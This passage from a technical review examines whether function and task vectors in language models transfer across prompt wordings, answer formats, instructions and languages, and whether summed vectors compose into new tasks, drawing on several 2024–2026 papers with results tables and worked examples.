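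That inference is too strong because nearly all of the templates name the task. One exception is "Yesterday I {X}, so I", which only implies the past tense. A vector that conveyed only "answer straight away, in one word" would therefore transfer across all eight wordings. Nadaf's results show that a vector still works when the request is rephrased, but not that it could replace the request. Todd's templates are a harder test in this respect, so their 40% is better evidence that a vector can supply the task itself.

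Nadaf also asked whether two vectors for the same task transfer better when they point in similar directions. The task alone accounts for 40.2% to 58.5% of the variance in accuracy across wordings, depending on the model. Adding the cosine similarity between the two vectors raises this by at most 1.1 percentage points. Nadaf found thousands of cases where the similarity was above 0.80 but accuracy was below 0.40.

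Base Llama has 4,616 of these cases but only 672 combinations of task and wordings, so the count must include the same pair at several layers. Two vectors from a late layer can be almost identical and still both fail, because injection doesn't work at late layers. Similarity is a poor predictor when all layers are analyzed together, but it might be a better one at the layers where injection works.

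### When the model has to choose from a list

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, changed the format of the answer as well as the wording. They presented seven relations, such as antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, in three formats each: open-ended English, open-ended French, and English multiple choice, where the model picks a letter from four options. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 72 billion weights. For each prompt, they built a function vector from the one to five heads with the largest causal effect.

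Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. Within a format, vectors in Llama 70B had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered all seven relations. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the word it chose, so the switch from answering with words to answering with letters doesn't explain the grouping.

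Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They compared these similarities with a target that is 1 if the two prompts share a relation and 0 otherwise. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two lists. This invented example has four prompts, covering two tasks in two formats, which gives two pairs of each kind:

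| Pair of prompts | Target | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different format | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Same format, different task | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Different task and format | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Head A groups the prompts by format and scores −0.5, while Head B groups them by task and scores 1. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. The ranking does not depend on whether a head affects the model's answer.

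The top 20 heads in the two rankings are mostly different, with between zero and four in common, depending on the model. The rankings overlap more further down. In Llama 8B, the top 100 lists share 28 heads, when about 10 would be expected by chance.

Concept vectors group by relation across formats, but this is partly guaranteed because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for that property. Steering is a more independent test.

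### Steering within and across formats

The steering prompts contained three English examples of one relation, followed by two examples of translation from English to French. Without a vector, the models tended to continue with the translation, and the vector was supposed to bring back the first relation. For the query "salty", with antonyms as the first relation, these were the largest increases in probability in Llama 70B, in percentage points:

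| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from English prompts has the largest effect on the intended answer, and the other two function vectors do not produce that answer. The vector from French prompts promotes "su" and "dou", which begin "sucré" and "doux", both French for "sweet", so it conveys both the antonym and the language. In the larger models, vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the output towards French almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did, so these vectors may convey "use the foreign language" without specifying which one.

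More broadly, function vectors again usually gave larger gains when the formats matched, and concept vectors gave smaller but steadier gains when they didn't. Opiełka and colleagues also measured steadiness by comparing the model's output probabilities after injecting vectors from different formats. Concept vectors scored better on this measure too, but a vector with no effect would get a perfect score, so their weaker effects may account for some of the advantage.

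Concept vectors do almost nothing in a zero-shot prompt, and activation patching doesn't identify the attention heads they come from. In the steering test, the prompt contained three examples of the right relation, so the vector only had to strengthen a task that was already present. The language also came from the prompt, since concept vectors from English prompts promoted the Spanish answer when the examples were Spanish antonyms.

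The models do contain a fairly abstract representation of "antonym", but it isn't the main cause of their answers when they learn from examples. Opiełka and colleagues describe function vectors as less abstract, closer to "antonym in multiple-choice format". They suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation that the function-vector heads then carry out, or that the concept heads may only be a backup. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

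### Vectors from written instructions

A prompt can also state the task outright, as in "Map a country to its capital city". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extends Todd's method to instructions like this. The researchers had a larger model write the instructions and kept the five that worked best for each task.

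To choose heads, they needed prompts that don't convey the task, so they replaced the instruction with random tokens, Wikipedia text or an instruction for another task, matched for length and for the probability the model assigned them. They couldn't shuffle labels because these prompts have no examples. They then followed Todd's patching procedure and kept the top 20 heads.

In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%, averaged over about 50 tasks. The written instructions gave 83% and 85% in the chat versions of Llama 3B and 8B, so the vectors recover much, but not all, of the instructions' effect. The vectors worked better in chat models than in base models. In three base models, a vector from the chat version raised accuracy nearly as much as it did in the chat version.

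Davidson and colleagues found mostly different attention heads when they used examples than when they used instructions. Of the top 20 heads from each method, 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Vectors from examples did best on shuffled-label prompts, while vectors from instructions did best on zero-shot prompts. Each type did worse in the other's setting.

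Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which could mean they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from stronger steering.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using the heads from one method and the average outputs from the other. Heads chosen with instructions mostly worked better with outputs from examples than the reverse. They take this as a sign that learning from examples is more basic to these models. The causal effects they report as support are less convincing. These are the average effects in the chat version of Llama 8B:

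| Heads chosen with | Effect on prompts with examples | Effect on prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

The instruction heads have a larger effect when the prompt contains examples (0.0037) than the example heads have when it contains instructions (0.0019). However, Davidson and colleagues point out that the strongest heads have a larger effect with examples (0.0147) than with instructions (0.0067), although the typical head does not. As a percentage of the effect of the heads chosen for each setting, the instruction heads reach 25% and the example heads 28%. The example heads' relative advantage is clearer in the other three models for which Davidson and colleagues report these figures.

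Different heads may also carry the same task information. Pham and colleagues used two methods to rank heads on the same prompts and got mostly different heads but similar accuracy. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a common representation their method can't find.

### From one language to another

In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026), Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues tested whether a translation vector works only for its target language. They made vectors from English words paired with French, German or Spanish ones, in three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. They added each vector to zero-shot prompts and looked up the correct translations of 120 English words in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

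A vector from a single language pair moved the correct translation up the model's ranking in all ten languages. Several languages often appeared among the most promoted words. For "password" in Llama-3.2-3B, the vector promoted the Spanish "contraseña" much more than the Chinese and Czech words. For "fridge" in Gemma-2-2B, the most promoted word was the English "refrigerator", so the vector may represent something even looser than translation, such as "another word for this".

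The language pairs also shared most of their top ten heads, with 8 common to all pairs in Gemma, 7 in Llama and 6 in Tiny Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere. When Laiyk and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the hidden state, correct translations ranked lower in other languages too. Accuracy on standard benchmarks changed by three points at most, so the removal didn't broadly damage the models.

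Laiyk and colleagues point out that a word can rise from 10,000th place to 5,000th, a large improvement, and still be far from the top, so a higher ranking doesn't mean the model gets the answer right. Da Silva and colleagues found translation out of English hard to steer with prompts that don't indicate the language. This could be because the vector conveys "translate" more clearly than "into French".

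*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured performance directly on labeling the emotions in a sentence, a task whose answers don't depend on a target language. The measure is F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed emotions and wrongly added ones. On English sentences, Qwen3-8B scored 36.4 without a vector and 53.7 with one from English examples. Vectors from German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian examples gave 50.5 to 54.4.

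The language of the examples therefore made little difference, but the prompts already contained the instruction and the list of emotions, as in Nadaf's experiments. Xue and colleagues then made the prompts harder by adding irrelevant labels, such as colours and nations, which lowered the English score to 0.6. The English vector raised it to 48.6. As with capitals, a vector that only made the possible answers more likely could produce much of that increase.

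### Can perpendicular vectors carry the same task?

Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared task representation should show up as cosine similarity between formats. It would, but the similarity could be very small. Suppose every vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a task part of length 1, and that different parts are perpendicular. Each vector then has a squared length of 10, and

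$$\cos(\text{same format, different task}) = \tfrac{9}{10}, \qquad \cos(\text{same task, different format}) = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

The first value matches the 0.90 they found within a format. The second means the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, even though their task parts are identical. Function vectors are especially prone to this because they keep what all prompts in a format share. Taking a mean difference, as Nadaf does, removes much of that shared part, so cosine similarities from the two papers aren't comparable.

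Another experiment by Opiełka and colleagues suggests that there is a shared part. They took head outputs from multiple-choice prompts and patched them, one head at a time, into open-ended English prompts with broken examples. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 in Llama 70B. The broken examples still showed the model how to reply, so the head only had to supply the task. But in the steering test, the vector was added at ten times its measured size, and the format part may have overwhelmed the rest. Patching in the other direction, from open-ended English into multiple choice, had an effect of only 0.02.

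Even perpendicular vectors can produce the same behaviour. If a later component depends only on the sum of two numbers in the hidden state, adding (2, 0) has the same effect on it as adding (0, 2). Nadaf cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. Vectors that point in almost the same direction can also have different effects. For example, (10, 0) and (10, 1) have a cosine similarity above 0.99, but only (10, 1) affects a component that depends on just the second number.

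Whether a vector transfers depends more on how much the new prompt changes what the model has to do than on the vector's angle to another vector. If the prompt uses new labels or rephrases the question, the model still has to produce the same word. If the target language changes, the relation is the same but the word is different, and the vector may still steer the model toward the old language. Multiple choice also changes the computation, because the model has to compare the options and pick one instead of recalling a word.

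One could check for a shared task part by averaging the multiple-choice vectors over all seven relations and subtracting that average from each vector. If what remained of the antonym vector made the model produce "sweet" after "salty" in an open-ended prompt, the format part would have been the main obstacle.

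## Can vectors be combined to produce new tasks?

If researchers could add vectors for two tasks together, they might get a model to perform a task that nobody has extracted a vector for. Todd and colleagues tried this with tasks on lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item (Italy), copy the last item (France), name the first country's capital (Rome) or name the last country's capital (Paris). They extracted function vectors for the first three of these tasks and combined them to build a vector for the last country's capital:

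$$v_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

This should work if each vector is a sum of separate parts. Suppose one part selects an item, another determines what to do with it, and a part $c$ is common to all list tasks. Then

$$(c + \text{last} + \text{copy}) + (c + \text{first} + \text{capital}) - (c + \text{first} + \text{copy}) = c + \text{last} + \text{capital}$$

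and the model should answer "Paris" when the researcher adds the result to a prompt that contains only the list. Todd and colleagues compared the composed vector with ten examples in the prompt and with a vector extracted directly from such examples. These are the accuracies in GPT-J, which this time include queries the model gets wrong with examples:

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
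|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Capitalise first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The composed vector beats the extracted one on every task except French, though only barely on plurals. It also beats the ten examples on three tasks. The capitals score is especially good, because picking one of five countries at random and naming its capital would score only 0.20.

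The composed vector scores 0.60 and the extracted vector 0.15, so the parts don't add up exactly. If they did, the two vectors would be identical and get the same score. Perhaps the prompts about the first country give a cleaner "capital" part, since GPT-J is poor at naming the last country's capital even with examples. The composed vector could also be longer, which would make the injection stronger. Rescaling both vectors to the same length would test the second explanation.

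### Do the failures fit?

Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word from the prompt and transforming it are separate mechanisms, and that each part of the composed vector triggers one of them. Some of the low scores are compatible with this. GPT-J's extracted vector for past tenses is also weak, so the composed vector probably scores low there because a function vector captures the task poorly, not because the parts don't combine.

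A fairer measure of composition is the change from the extracted vector to the composed one. It varies between models:

| Task on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.15 → 0.60 | 0.73 → 0.37 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| Past tense | 0.18 → 0.29 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| Antonym | 0.02 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.17 | 0.43 → 0.47 |
| English to French | 0.16 → 0.06 | 0.32 → 0.12 | 0.13 → 0.17 |

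In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector matches or beats the extracted one on all eight tasks, but in Llama 2 13B, accuracy on capitals falls by half. The proposed explanation doesn't predict that drop, because the same selection and transformation combine well in the other two models. Either the 13B model keeps the two steps less separate, or something went wrong with the injection.

The wrong answers would help explain these failures, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between different errors. If the model output "Rome", it selected the wrong country, and if it output "France", it skipped the transformation.

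### Adding up the parts of a visual task

Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) added task vectors without subtracting any in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*. Their tasks concern the shape, colour, material, size and position of objects in a picture. In one example, the answer to "cube" is "yes" and the answer to "red cube" is "no". They took a hidden state from three examples about shape and another from three examples about colour, added both to the state of a query about shape and colour, and compared the result with a vector from examples that combine the two attributes.

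The table averages their scores over the pairs of attributes they tested in all three models, five for computer-generated scenes and three for photographs.

| Model | Pictures | Three examples | Extracted vector | Summed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | Generated | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Generated | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Generated | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| IDEFICS-8B | Photographs | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
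| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Photographs | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Photographs | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The sum does about as well as the extracted vector in every model on photographs, but only in IDEFICS on generated scenes. The paper's main results come from IDEFICS.

As a control, Shi and colleagues summed randomly chosen attribute vectors. In IDEFICS, these sums averaged 0.37 on the generated scenes and 0.26 on the photographs, so it matters which attributes go into the sum. But if every answer is "yes" or "no", guessing would score about 0.50, so the model must often have produced neither word when given a random sum. Part of the right sum's advantage may therefore be that it makes the model answer in the correct form.

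They also checked whether the summed and extracted vectors were similar. On generated scenes, their cosine similarity was 0.86 to 0.90 in LLaVA and 0.74 to 0.83 in IDEFICS, yet LLaVA's sums hardly worked on those scenes. Random sums reached about 0.80 in LLaVA, so most of the similarity comes from what all the vectors have in common. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same for both kinds of vector, but this overlap is hard to judge without the figure for random sums.

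Sums of three vectors gave mixed results in four tasks. The sum scored higher than the extracted vector for colour, size and material (0.96 vs. 0.86), but lower for shape, colour and position (0.52 vs. 0.77).

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, used weighted sums to produce relations that had no vector of their own. They had vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of", and wanted the model to name the object diagonally above and to the left of another. They set the weights from one solved example, in which $x_1$ is the reference object and $y_1$ the right answer:

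$$w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}$$

If the "above" and "left of" vectors each give the right object a probability of 0.4 and the other two vectors each give it 0.1, the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted sum scored 45.1% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 28.7% for four examples in the prompt. In OpenFlamingo it scored 16.8%, compared with 8.1% for the examples, but picking at random from the five objects in each picture besides the reference object would score 20%.

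Adding vectors can also go wrong when they aren't orthogonal. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors that make a model's tone "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". If each vector has length 1, the sum's component along either original vector is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 for the first pair and 1 + 0.46 = 1.46 for the second, so adding them weakens the first pair of tones and exaggerates the second. When the vectors differ in length, the longer one can also dominate the sum.

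### Several answers at once

Adding two task vectors could have two different effects. In composition, the model applies one operation to the result of another. In superposition, it keeps several tasks active and gives some probability to the answer for each. If the tasks are "give the antonym" and "translate into Spanish", composition turns "bogus" into "auténtico", while superposition makes both "authentic" and "falso" likely.

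Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, showed that mixed prompts produce superposition. One of their prompts contained 20 examples each of sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, in random order, followed by "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of about 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. They describe the output roughly as a mixture:

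$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The weights don't simply match each task's share of the examples, which was a quarter. The match was closer in a small GPT-2 model that Xiong and colleagues trained to pick out one character from a string of eight. Each training prompt contained only one task, but when half the examples in a test prompt called for the second character and half for the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5.

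The tasks are superposed only in the probabilities for the next token. After the model produces a token, it tends to continue with the task that token belongs to, so it usually performs only one task in a single reply.

Xiong and colleagues then looked at the task vectors in Llama-3 8B. A prompt with equal numbers of examples from two tasks gave a vector roughly halfway between the vectors for the separate tasks, at least in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the groups. One would expect this if a prompt's vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its examples, as *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* found. They also made such mixtures directly and injected them:

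$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1 - \lambda) V_2$$

The mixture made the answers to both tasks likely, but it gave irrelevant outputs more probability than a mixed prompt did. The answers' probabilities also followed λ less closely than they followed the share of examples in a mixed prompt. Xiong and colleagues conclude that mixing task vectors is enough to produce superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

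Softmax may account for some of the mismatch. Suppose only two answers matter, and $V_1$ puts the first 8 points ahead while $V_2$ puts it 8 points behind. If the scores mix in proportion to λ, then at λ = 0.7 the first answer leads by 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2 points, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.96. A prompt with 70% of its examples from the first task should give about 0.70 if the model tracks the proportions. To match that 0.70, the later layers would have to mix probabilities instead of scores.

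Small transformers can learn to mix their predictions roughly in proportion to the weights on their task vectors. Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of a hidden state with a random mixture of task vectors and compared the model's predictions with the same mixture of the tasks' predictions. For example, if one die rolls a six half the time and another a tenth of the time, an equal mixture should give a six a probability of 0.30. The intervention reduced the mismatch, measured by KL divergence (which is zero for identical distributions), from 0.11 to 0.03 in the dice model and from 0.23 to 0.06 in a model of Markov chains. In the Markov chain model, assigning the weights to the wrong vectors reduced it only to between 0.14 and 0.20. Both models were trained on data in which mixing predictions is the best strategy, so a large language model may do it less accurately.

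Mixing examples of two tasks in a prompt doesn't usually make a model compose them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on nine combined tasks, such as replacing two words with their opposites and swapping them, so that "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each step alone and usually some of the full task. More examples of the full task improved performance, but more examples of the single steps generally reduced it. In the opposites-and-swapping task, this was because the models more often performed only one step as the number of examples for that step grew. This is what one would expect if the models mixed the tasks instead of composing them, and adding two task vectors could easily have the same effect.

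### What would a convincing test need?

None of the successful sums so far required the model to apply operations in a particular order. Picking the last country in a list and naming its capital gives the same answer as listing all the capitals and picking the last one. The model can check the two conditions in "red cube" in either order, and a diagonal direction lies between two others. But order often matters. Adding 10 to 7 and then doubling gives 34, while doubling first and then adding 10 gives 24. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes, for vectors that change behaviour, that a sum of two vectors is the same in either order. The sum therefore can't specify which answer the researcher wants.

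Injecting the vectors at different layers might determine the order in which the model performs the tasks. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites work in which several vectors interfered with each other at the same layer and worked better at separate ones, but that work concerns behaviours rather than tasks. A good test would use vectors for "add 10" and "double" with an input of 7, and check whether swapping their layers changes the answer from 34 to 24.

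The test should also combine two operations that each change the word, such as giving the antonym and translating into Spanish, and count how often the model gives each likely answer. For "bogus", the model could answer "authentic" by giving only the antonym, "falso" by only translating, or "auténtico" by doing both. Neither vector alone, rescaled to the length of the sum, should produce "auténtico", and neither should the sum of the antonym vector and a vector for an unrelated task. A single trained vector that carries several tasks wouldn't count as composition if the prompt still selects one task at a time.

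A right answer wouldn't prove that the model carried out both steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B while it performed two-step tasks from examples. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym typically became visible in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never became visible. The model seems to go straight from the film to the year, perhaps because it learned that link in training, although the lens can miss information. A vector that triggers such a direct link would score well without combining the two steps.

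A researcher could therefore look for "authentic" in the hidden states after injecting the two vectors, then replace the state that carries it with one that carries "small". If the answer changed to "pequeño", the translation step must be using the antonym step's output.

Failures of combined vectors also need a control, because the model itself may be unable to combine the steps of a task. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models often fail at a two-step task even when they can do each step separately. Across four tasks, the smallest Llama 3 model they tested failed in 72% of such cases, and the largest, which has 405 billion weights, failed in 39%. Researchers should therefore test the vectors only on queries that the model answers correctly when the prompt contains examples of the full task.
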